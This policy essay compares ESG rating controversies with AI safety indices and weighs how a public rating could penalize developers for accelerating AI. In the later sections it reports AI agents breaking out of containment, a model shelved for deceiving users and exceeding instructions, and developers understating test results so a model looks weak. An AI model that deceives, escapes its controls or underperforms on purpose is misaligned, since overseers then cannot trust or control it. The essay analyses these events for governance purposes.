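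*The ESG Mirage* (Simpson, Rathi and Kishan, 2021), a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation, showed how far MSCI's ESG ratings are from what many buyers expect. The reporters read MSCI's reports on 155 upgrades it gave to companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between January 2020 and June 2021. MSCI's main reasons included annual staff surveys, anti-corruption policies, data protection and whistleblower plans. It cited an absolute cut in emissions as a key reason for only one upgrade. Environmental factors of any kind made up 26% of the reasons.

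As many as half of the companies in the investigation received upgrades because MSCI had changed its rating method, not because they had adopted a new policy (Ilango, 2023).

MSCI's ratings of these companies may still be right, because a rating of financial risk should account for data leaks and bribery scandals, which can cost shareholders a great deal. The problem arises when a saver buys a fund full of A-rated companies believing they do less harm than others.

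### Tesla out, Exxon Mobil in

In May 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices removed Tesla from the S&P 500 ESG Index but kept the oil company Exxon Mobil. International Business Times' *Tesla Removed From S&P 500 ESG Index, Prompting Musk Pushback* lists S&P's reasons, including claims of racial discrimination, crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot system, and a lack of published detail on its low-carbon strategy and codes of business conduct. Margaret Dorn, who ran S&P's ESG indices in North America, granted that Tesla's cars help reduce emissions but wrote, in a post quoted by Yahoo Finance, that the company had "fallen behind its peers when examined through a wider ESG lens".

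Exxon Mobil stayed in the S&P 500 ESG Index when Tesla was removed mostly because the index compared Exxon with other energy companies and Tesla with other carmakers. According to ESG Today's *Tesla Removed from S&P 500 ESG Index*, the index aims to keep roughly the same mix of industries as the ordinary S&P 500, so it has to include some energy companies. Oil companies were not guaranteed a place, however, and the same review removed Chevron. Dorn (2022) describes the index as a compromise between tracking the broad market and improving on its sustainability, and mentions that S&P had just widened its exclusions to cover business such as oil sands.

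Tesla's own score had hardly changed over the year, but other carmakers' scores had risen. Its entry into the index a year earlier was also limited evidence about its conduct. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Tesla's Standing in the S&P 500 ESG Index* (2021) acknowledged that the index's method might explain the entry as much as Tesla's improvement did.

S&P gave good reasons for marking down a company's conduct. A carmaker should publish its code of conduct and deal with discrimination in its factories, whatever kind of cars it makes. But an investor who wanted to slow climate change would have cared mainly about how many gasoline cars Tesla's cars replace, and she could have learned very little about that from Tesla's removal.

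FLI avoids one of these problems because its nine companies are all in the same industry, so readers don't have to wonder whether Anthropic came first only because it was compared with a weak group. The other problem remains, because a developer's largest effect may lie outside what FLI grades, as Tesla's lay outside what S&P graded.

### Why six raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six large agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For credit ratings it is about 0.99. Credit raters all try to predict whether a company will fail to repay its debts, whereas each ESG rater has to decide what good performance means.

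The researchers then sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined them, and calculated how much each kind of difference contributed to the disagreement.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
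| Weight | Both count labor and lobbying, but one gives labor more weight | 6% |

Differences in weights accounted for little of the disagreement among the six ESG rating agencies. Arguments about ratings often concern weights because they are easy to see and change.

Critics who want AI indices to count acceleration are asking for a change of scope, which would immediately create a measurement problem. AI raters agree fairly well partly because they read the same documents, and no such documents exist for a developer's effect on its rivals. Two organizations scoring this effect would probably disagree more than ESG agencies do about labor practices, because those agencies can use lawsuits and turnover figures.

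Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others, even after the researchers controlled for the company and the category. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. In an earlier version of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) suggest that agencies may cause it by assigning analysts to companies instead of to subjects.

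The same effect could influence FLI's panelists. Anthropic's lead in five of the six domains may mean that it is generally more careful, or that a good impression in one domain raised its scores in others. FLI could test this by giving some panelists the evidence for a single domain with the companies' names removed, although they would probably recognize Anthropic from its documents.

Who pays for a rating may also affect it. Investors pay ESG raters, so the raters aren't tempted to flatter the companies they rate. But investors dislike having to reshuffle their portfolios when ratings change. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes how Berg and three other researchers tried to reconstruct MSCI's scores from 2014 to 2022 using its published rules. The final scores clustered just short of the thresholds for a change in letter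 grade, but the raw scores did not. The researchers concluded that MSCI's review committees had kept companies from crossing those thresholds.

MSCI rejects this. It says that the researchers could not fully reproduce its scoring and that its current ratings of about 9,000 companies and other issuers show no systematic bunching. It also says it updated its method to address earlier patterns, so the scores could have bunched before 2022 and stopped since. Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because, as MIT Sloan points out, there is no clean way to verify that an ESG rating is correct. AI graders have the same freedom in scoring, though no client is asking them for stable grades.

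Requiring every rater to use one method would end the disagreement without making the ratings more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

### Bad marks predicted pollution and good marks did not

The most direct test of an ESG rating is to compare it with what the company did next. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, ran this test on KLD, then one of the oldest and most influential raters. KLD gave companies up to seven environmental "strengths", such as recycling or clean energy, and up to seven "concerns", such as hazardous waste or trouble with regulators. The study compared KLD's ratings of 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003 with their later toxic emissions, fines and spills, controlling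 for company size and industry.

Concerns did predict later harm. The table gives the average difference that went with one additional concern.

| Later outcome | One more concern | One more concern, among companies with the same past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of fines | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Chance of a major spill | 19% greater | 15% greater |

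The last column is the stricter test. Companies that pollute heavily one year usually do so the next, so last year's emissions alone predict this year's fairly well. KLD's concerns added some information beyond that.

The number of strengths, by contrast, had no large or statistically significant relation to any of these outcomes. Only one individual strength, good environmental communications, was associated with consistently lower fines. Companies with more strengths also tended to have slightly more concerns, perhaps because companies with serious pollution problems have more reason to set up programs to deal with them. Many academics nevertheless subtracted concerns from strengths to get a single score, so a recycling program could cancel out a record of fines.

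KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. It flagged only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to their sales (roughly the top 3%) for substantial emissions. It flagged 81% of the largest polluters in absolute terms. The emissions figures were public, so KLD could have flagged them all.

Fund managers don't seem to have fixed this. In *Do the Socially Responsible Walk the Talk*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found barely any correlation between whether a company was in the largest ESG exchange-traded fund or the largest ESG mutual fund and its federal record of environmental and labor violations.

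KLD's strengths resemble much of what AI indices reward, such as policies, programs and published plans, while its concerns were closer to a record of incidents. If the same pattern held for AI, a reader would learn more from a list of a developer's broken promises and accidents than from credit for its plans. FLI could help by publishing a separate score for negative evidence. The parallel is limited, though, because KLD's strengths were yes-or-no marks, and its strengths and concerns together covered at most about 14 subjects. A well-designed AI test that stops a dangerous release is also a better safeguard than a recycling policy.

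### Good and harm done through other companies

Even an accurate account of a company's own pollution would leave out its effects elsewhere. Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen (2020), in *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect*, studied one such effect, the invention of green technology. They examined about 2.1 million US patents granted to public companies from 1980 to 2017 and used an official classification to identify those that could help the environment. On average, 8.3% of an industry's patents were green, compared with about 22% in the energy sector.

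Energy companies' green patents also received more citations than other companies', and 74% of those citations came from outside the industry, so other inventors were building on them. Exxon researchers produced two early solar patents in the 1970s, decades before the term ESG existed. Yet energy companies had lower environmental scores, and many ESG funds exclude them.

The raters even seemed to treat green patents differently depending on a company's sector. Outside the energy sector, a company with many green patents scored about 2 points higher on the environment, where the average was 56. An energy company with a comparably large number scored about 5 points below the average company, although this estimate was only marginally significant. The journal version of *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect* explains the patents as investments by oil companies in technologies that might otherwise make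 them obsolete.

The study's "energy sector" includes electric utilities, metal mines and waste companies, so the 22% does not describe oil companies alone. A patent also cuts no emissions until somebody uses it, and an oil company's inventions would have to do a lot of good to offset the harm from its oil. Cohen and colleagues show only that a company with a low score for its own footprint can contribute a lot to other people's efforts to cut emissions, which the score does not measure.

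A company can also improve its record by transferring harm to another company. According to research summarized in National Affairs, companies that sell their polluting plants get higher ESG ratings, even though pollution doesn't fall after the sale. The buyers face weaker environmental pressure and often have supply or joint-venture ties to the sellers.

The sale of a polluting plant is the closest ESG parallel to the charge that Anthropic does harm through its rivals. But the sale is a single, documented transaction, and the pollution figures before and after it are public. A rater could correct for it by tracking the plant's pollution after the sale. Nobody can trace a rival's decision to move faster to Anthropic's influence in the same way.

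### What ratings do to companies

Poor ratings seem to push some companies to improve. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that after KLD began rating many more companies, those that received poor environmental ratings improved more than other companies did. The improvement came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and from those that had cheap ways to improve. AI developers may fit this pattern, since publishing a whistleblower policy is far cheaper than delaying a model.

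Ratings also redirect money, which can work against their purpose. Sustainable investors usually buy shares in clean ("green") companies and avoid polluting ("brown") ones, which should make it cheaper for green companies to raise money and more expensive for brown ones. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how companies' emissions respond when the cost of raising money changes.

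Their theory is that companies favor earlier profits when investors demand higher returns. Suppose a cement maker can keep its old kiln, which will net $100 million next year, or build a cleaner one that will net $130 million in five years. If investors demand a return of 5% a year, the cleaner kiln is worth about $102 million today and the old one about $95 million. If they demand 8%, the cleaner kiln is worth only about $88 million and the old one about $93 million, so the company keeps the old, more polluting kiln.

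The data fit this theory. The Evidence-Based Investor reports that when a brown company's cost of capital rises by one percentage point, its emissions rise by about 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales. Green companies show no significant response.

To show why the difference matters, Hartzmark and Shue compare Travelers, an insurer that emitted 33,477 tons of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a building materials company that emitted about 5.1 million tons. If Martin Marietta responded like the average high-emission company, a one-percentage-point rise in its cost of capital would add some 31,000 tons a year to its emissions. Travelers would have to eliminate nearly all of its own emissions to offset that increase.

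Sustainable investors could still encourage high-emitting companies to cut emissions by rewarding those that do. But Hartzmark and Shue (2026) find in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that investors mostly look at percentage cuts, which are easy for a company that emits almost nothing. A 1% cut at Martin Marietta would eliminate 51,000 tons of emissions, compared with about 3,300 tons for a 10% cut at Travelers.

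In a post for investors, Hartzmark and Shue wrote that the dominant strategy "may actually be counterproductive", but they were more cautious in their paper. Total emissions could still fall if brown companies shrank and green ones replaced their output. Economists also disagree about whether sustainable investors have changed any company's cost of capital, since other investors can buy the shares they sell. Hartzmark and Shue therefore used changes in the cost of capital that had other causes, and assumed that companies would respond to ESG pressure in the same way.

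Half of this argument may apply to AI. A low-rated developer that struggles to raise money or hire could cut its safety testing first, because testing costs money now and any benefit comes later. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

Investors who follow ESG ratings often end up with companies like Travelers, which have little capacity to do harm. The FLI ranking instead leads engineers and investors to Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI models in the world. Extra money and talent there could raise or lower total risk considerably.

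### Attempts to measure effects

The simplest remedy is to look at emissions instead of scores. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy explains that the environmental scores of S&P Global, another large rater, draw on what companies report about their targets, policies and initiatives. Emissions figures are harder to embellish. Companies usually report them in three "scopes": their own emissions, those from the energy they buy, and those from their suppliers and customers. The third scope is often the largest and the least reliable, and MSCI gave credit for emissions targets that left it out.

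Emissions data have made comparisons like the one between Travelers and Martin Marietta possible, but they cover only harm. To credit Tesla for its cars, a rater needs to estimate avoided emissions, which are the emissions a product prevents elsewhere. Suppose an electric car causes 1 ton of emissions a year and a gasoline car causes 4. Each sale of an electric car avoids 3 tons a year if the buyer would otherwise have bought a gasoline car, but none if she would have bought another company's electric car. The battery maker may also claim the same 3 tons as the carmaker.

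Carbon accountants have to choose a baseline, which is the same problem as deciding whether someone else would have built Anthropic's models. They can at least survey buyers and look up what share of new cars are electric, but that evidence doesn't settle the choice, and a company that does its own accounting has an obvious reason to choose the dirtiest baseline.

Impact-weighted accounts put a price on a company's effects and set them beside its profits. Researchers at Harvard Business School began a project to develop such accounts in 2019. Other economists have done a similar calculation for carbon alone, using the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that each ton does $190 of damage. They put the total damage at about 44% of the profits of the companies they studied, Fortune (2023) reported. At $190 a ton, Martin Marietta's emissions in 2021 did about $970 million of damage,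 or 19% of its sales, and Travelers' emissions did about $6 million, or 0.02% of its sales.

The price makes very different companies comparable, but it doesn't show who is responsible. The economists counted only direct emissions, so they did not count emissions from the gasoline a driver burns against the company that sold it. One of them warned that it was "not possible to divide responsibility for these damages" between the companies and their customers.

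A European Union regulation adopted in 2024 requires ESG raters to obtain authorization, publish their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They must also disclose whether a rating covers risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. The regulation leaves the choice of method to the raters. Most of its duties are due to start in July 2026, and it is too new for anyone to know how much effect it has had.

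By 2026, none of these remedies had replaced the ordinary ESG rating. MSCI still rates financial risk and now says so plainly. Investors who want to know about a company's effects have to consult emissions data or make their own estimates. AI safety indices could easily copy the European disclosure rule. FLI could print a line beside each grade saying that the grade covers the developer's conduct but not its effect on rivals.

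### Where the comparison with AI fails

Bloomberg's main complaint about MSCI, that it rates risks to the company, does not apply to FLI. The institute aims to protect the public, and the companies' investors don't pay its panel. An AI index built like MSCI's would lower Anthropic's score for lawsuits and regulations that threaten its profits, but it might ignore a danger that no court or government was likely to act on, whereas FLI has a separate domain for such dangers.

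FLI's campaigning on AI policy could bias it in other ways. But that pressure differs from a rater's wish to please paying clients, so the evidence about MSCI's committees doesn't apply to FLI's panel.

A bigger difference is that engineers can meter emissions or calculate them from fuel bills, but nobody can meter catastrophic risk. A ton of carbon does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a rater can add up tons across companies. Researchers had 588 companies and annual pollution figures to compare with KLD's strengths, so they could discover within a few years that the strengths predicted nothing. FLI's nine grades for existential safety can't be checked this way.

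The most natural lesson from ESG, to measure outcomes instead of scoring policies, applies less well to AI. A climate investor who distrusts MSCI's ratings can look up a company's emissions, but someone who distrusts FLI's grades has no similar figure for a developer's catastrophic risk. Practice scores are therefore easier to defend in AI, though they are also harder to test.

Even for carbon, meters measure only what comes out of a company's own chimneys, which corresponds to an AI developer's residual risk. To estimate how Tesla's cars affect other people's driving, or how Exxon's solar patents affect other people's power plants, analysts still have to guess what would have happened without them. AI raters have to make the same kind of guess about a developer's effect on its rivals.

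## Could a public rating penalize acceleration without perverse incentives?

Even if raters could measure how much a developer speeds up the field, they would still have to decide whether to lower its grade for doing so. The proposal is to estimate how many months earlier a level of capability arrived because of the developer, and to set the penalty accordingly. A company that reaches a new level first now gains publicity, customers and recruits. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence. With a penalty, such a release would also hurt the developer's reputation, so a company that held back would look better to engineers, officials and investors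 who care about safety.

Even a small penalty could change which company ranks first. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points on the FLI index in July 2026. A deduction of 0.2 points for each month of acceleration would put OpenAI first if raters judged that Anthropic had brought the frontier forward by at least two months more than OpenAI had. Estimates of pace are too uncertain to rule out a two-month error.

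The larger worry is that a penalty would create a perverse incentive, a reward that leads the developer to act against the rating's purpose. A developer can improve its pace score by slowing down, but it may find easier ways.

### How developers might respond

No index has penalized acceleration yet, so evidence of how developers would respond has to come from similar situations. A response counts as observed if AI developers have already reacted that way to another rating, plausible if they have a clear motive and have done something similar for other reasons, and speculative if the case for it is mostly theoretical.

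Some companies already decline to answer surveys. xAI stopped answering FLI's survey, and Axios reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the latest one. Companies with good reputations do this too. For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues had to gather information themselves on six developers, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so not responding already lowers a company's score. Under a pace penalty, however, a frank answer about training plans could lower the score more than not responding would.

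A company that lost points for each release would have another reason to keep its best model for its own staff, and less reason to announce it. Withholding a model this way is plausible. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it, though its reason was the model's hacking abilities, which it disclosed. A withheld model could still speed up research. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer that needs customers to pay for its computing power can't hide its best models for long, but it could delay each one by a few months and use it internally in the meantime.

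Companies could also plausibly understate test results, mostly for models that outsiders can't try. Customers would soon notice if a released model was better than its published scores. With an internal model, a company could report a low score without lying, by skipping the extra tools and careful prompting that bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research in August 2026 sounded more modest than its private one, even though no rater was penalizing it for speed.

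Careful developers might also lose staff and funds to careless ones. If a penalty persuaded a careful company to skip a generation of models, customers who wanted the best model would buy a rival's and help pay for its next training run. Engineers who wanted to work on the strongest systems might leave too. This is plausible, and many people inside the companies believe it, though they also have an interest in believing it because it gives their employers an excuse not to slow down alone.

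A penalty for releasing first might lead developers to time their releases just behind a rival's, but this is speculative. Suppose two companies finish equally strong models in March, and each waits for the other to release. If both wait until June, the public gets three more months to prepare. But the company that cares less about its grade will probably release earlier, and the other can follow the next morning without a penalty. Neither will have slowed its research. Banks have timed their balance sheets to lower their scores, but a bank gives up little by shrinking for a few days, whereas an AI developer would give up the attention that comes with being first.

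### What happens when raters reward only what they can see

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays only for the measured tasks, the employee puts less effort into the others. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time teaching pupils to think for themselves. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary and leave the teacher to divide her time sensibly.

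Raters can see when a developer releases a model, but not how fast its internal research is going or how freely it helps other companies' safety teams. A heavy penalty on releases would push developers to release less without giving them any reason to slow their research. This suggests keeping the penalty light unless raters can also see what happens inside the company.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people try to score well on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Design* gives the Foundation Model Transparency Index as an example. According to the chapter, scores jumped after the first edition because companies had learned which items counted, not because they had become more transparent. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the jump to new disclosures. Both accounts can be partly right, since a company may disclose new information but only on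 the items an index counts. Scores fell after the index's researchers rewrote most of the items, which is consistent with the textbook's explanation.

The chapter describes four ways a measure can fail. One fits acceleration well, where the measure tracks what we care about only because both have the same cause. Fast research leads to both early releases and dangerous systems, so early releases are a fair sign of danger. But once raters penalize early releases, a company can postpone a release without slowing its research.

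AI testers usually guard against gaming by keeping the test questions secret, so developers can't train their models to answer them. This works against companies that want a high score, but not against a company that wants its model to look weak, because it can make the model underperform without knowing the questions.

### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Heart surgery is the best-studied case of a public grade that changed behavior for the worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the number of deaths after coronary bypass operations, first by hospital and soon afterwards by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been, but surgeons know things about their patients that the data don't include, so they could still improve their figures by declining patients they expected to do badly.

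*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether they did. It used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, covering about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients and all elderly bypass patients, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Hospitals can't easily choose their heart attack patients, because they arrive as emergencies. So if heart attack patients stayed as ill as before while bypass patients became healthier, surgeons were probably selecting healthier patients for bypass.

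That is what happened in the two states. Bypass patients' illness before surgery, measured by their hospital use over the previous year, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, while heart attack patients showed no such decline. Surgeons operated more often, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

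Heart attack patients who were already sicker, as measured by a hospital stay the year before, did worse. The share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and second heart attacks also became more common. The evidence on deaths was weaker. Healthier patients gained only slightly. Hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by about 4%.

The report cards had some good effects. More of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals took steps to improve care, and claim only that the report cards did harm in the short run. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites later research in which publishing results led to both patient selection and better care.

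Researchers had previously called New York's report cards a success because fewer bypass patients died. They had studied only people who had surgery, so they missed anyone whom surgeons turned away. A rater who tracked only released AI models could make the same mistake. Releases would slow and grades would improve while companies kept using their strongest models internally.

The report cards were mandatory, so surgeons could avoid patients but could not avoid being rated. AI companies have an additional way out because they can refuse to answer FLI's survey.

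### Five designs

The simplest design is a separate grade for pace, which raters would print beside the overall grade without averaging the two. Averaging would help slow but careless companies. If pace were a seventh domain and last-placed Mistral got an A for it, its overall score would rise from 0.33 to about 0.85 without any new safeguards. Alibaba got a D- for roughly that score. A separate grade avoids this problem, but a company with an F for pace would still have strong reason to hide models or stop answering questions.

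A narrower design penalizes a developer only when its safeguards are inadequate for its models' capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already works somewhat like this. It requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the critical danger level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Raters could deduct points whenever a company reaches such a level before the matching safeguards work. They would need their own list of dangers, because companies can shorten theirs. In 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

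This penalty would normally tempt companies to avoid finding out how capable their models are, but raters could counter that by treating every untested danger as present. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If raters applied the same rule, a company that tested its models poorly would need the strictest safeguards, so good tests would be the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

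A third design gives credit for verified pauses and delays. Only companies that let somebody check can earn it, which gives them a reason to stay in the survey. But the credit needs a baseline, because otherwise a company could claim it for pausing a training run it had no chips for, or for delaying a launch that was already late. It could also earn credit for stopping a dangerous project that a more careful company would never have started.

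Raters could also credit companies for supporting rules that bind every developer. Such rules wouldn't put a careful company at a disadvantage, since its rivals would have to follow them too. But a company risks little by voicing support until a bill is close to passing, and it can praise regulation while its lobbyists weaken the bill.

Finally, raters could score internal models as well as released ones, so that a company can't improve its rating by withholding a model from release. This requires access that most developers don't give, and it would make the survey more intrusive. It works best alongside one of the other designs.

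The table shows how each design would change a developer's motive for each response.

| Design | Hide models | Understate tests | Leave surveys | Release second | Staff and funds go to careless rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pace grade | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | More likely |
| Penalty when capability outruns safeguards | Stronger, unless internal models count | Weaker if untested dangers count as present | Stronger | No change | Slightly more likely |
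| Credit for verified pauses | No change | Weaker, but may exaggerate danger | Weaker | Slightly stronger | More likely if pauses are long |
| Credit for backing binding rules | No change | No change | Slightly weaker | No change | No change |
| Scoring internal models too | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker | No change |

Penalizing only weak safeguards and counting internal models would remove most of the perverse incentives, except the incentive to leave the survey. Raters could reduce that one by giving companies that don't respond the worst score consistent with public evidence. But this combination would no longer penalize acceleration itself. A developer whose safeguards kept up with its models would lose no points, even if it scared every rival into cutting safety tests.

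### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

The designs would judge OpenAI's conduct in the summer and fall of 2026 differently. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI restricted much of its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. Closer monitoring was also using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

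Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, before the month was over (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Then, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

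A pace grade would have penalized OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra and given it little credit for shelving the next version, since the frontier had already moved. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so any delay was short.

OpenAI would have scored much better if the rating had given credit for pauses. It stopped valuable work for two weeks, said so publicly and gave up a launch. But a competitor that had contained its agents properly in July might not have needed to pause, and would then have earned no credit. Raters would also have had to find out whether the idle chips were used for other training, because OpenAI continued with smaller runs. Credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is also debatable, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI might have shelved it even if it cared only about sales.

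The safeguard penalty gives the most sensible results here. OpenAI would have lost points in July, when its models could defeat the barriers around them. OpenAI admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools, which supports the deduction. It could have regained the points as the new controls took effect, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would have prevented further deductions. If raters also scored internal models, they would have asked whether OpenAI's own staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, and under what controls.

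### The letter and Amodei's plans

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 28, 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). By early August, 1,324 people from frontier companies had signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

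Four of the five designs would have given the companies nothing for this letter, because it changed nobody's models, tests or release dates. The fifth, credit for backing binding rules, would have given them only a little, because the letter proposes no rule and most of the signatories signed as individuals. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a statement that OpenAI made as a company, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the means. A sensible rater would give a few points for that statement and keep most of the credit for companies that support the text of a specific rule.

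In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would make frontier developers answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would also require independent evaluators and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. An index that gave developers credit for pausing would likewise need to stop them from choosing the most lenient verifier.

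Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

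Sacks's objection matters to raters because credit for backing rules would also reward a company for backing self-serving ones. A waiting period could help the leading company by making it harder for others to overtake it. But Anthropic's June framework uses revenue and spending thresholds to cover very large developers, so it isn't an obvious attempt to burden startups. A wait after each much stronger model would also hold back whichever company has one, which in mid-2026 was Anthropic. Raters can't determine Amodei's motives, but they can read the proposed text and give less credit if it would restrict Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

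They could also ask whether Anthropic already observes the waiting period it recommends. Under the design that credits pauses, Anthropic would earn points only if it did. That would be a fair test of sincerity, but it would bring back the danger that a careful developer slows down alone and falls behind.

### Whether a rating can slow a race

Many people in the industry think only law or an agreement among developers can slow the race. In July, Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but each loses by slowing alone. The table illustrates how a rating could change developer A's payoff, in arbitrary units, where r is the value A places on the reputation it gains by slowing down.

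| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3 + r | 0 + r |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

Without a rating, r is zero and A does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If r is between 1 and 2, A prefers to slow down if its rival does, but still races if its rival races. A slows down regardless of what its rival does only if r is above 2. A rating with moderate influence could therefore help sustain an agreement to slow down, but it couldn't start one.

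A rating penalty would also have no effect on a company that doesn't care about its grade, which may be true of xAI. A law that fined developers more than 2 units for racing would make slowing down the better choice for every developer it covered, including those that ignore ratings. Foreign competitors might remain outside the law, which is why the letter asked for an international effort. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that companies and countries would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to an agreement.

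Supporters of ratings can reply that someone has to prepare for both. Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork, the world will be unable to coordinate when it needs to, or will have to use much worse methods. Raters can do part of this work now by testing ways to measure pace, working out what a verified pause requires, and recording which companies kept their promises when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Legislators have already used the transparency index. Tegmark also told Axios that FLI's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, though he has an interest in believing so.

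The most useful preparation may concern the pledges that companies have already made. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all say they would support a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them has committed to move first, and that their proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. An index could give full credit only to pledges that specify all three. Even the fastest developer could earn the points without giving up its lead.
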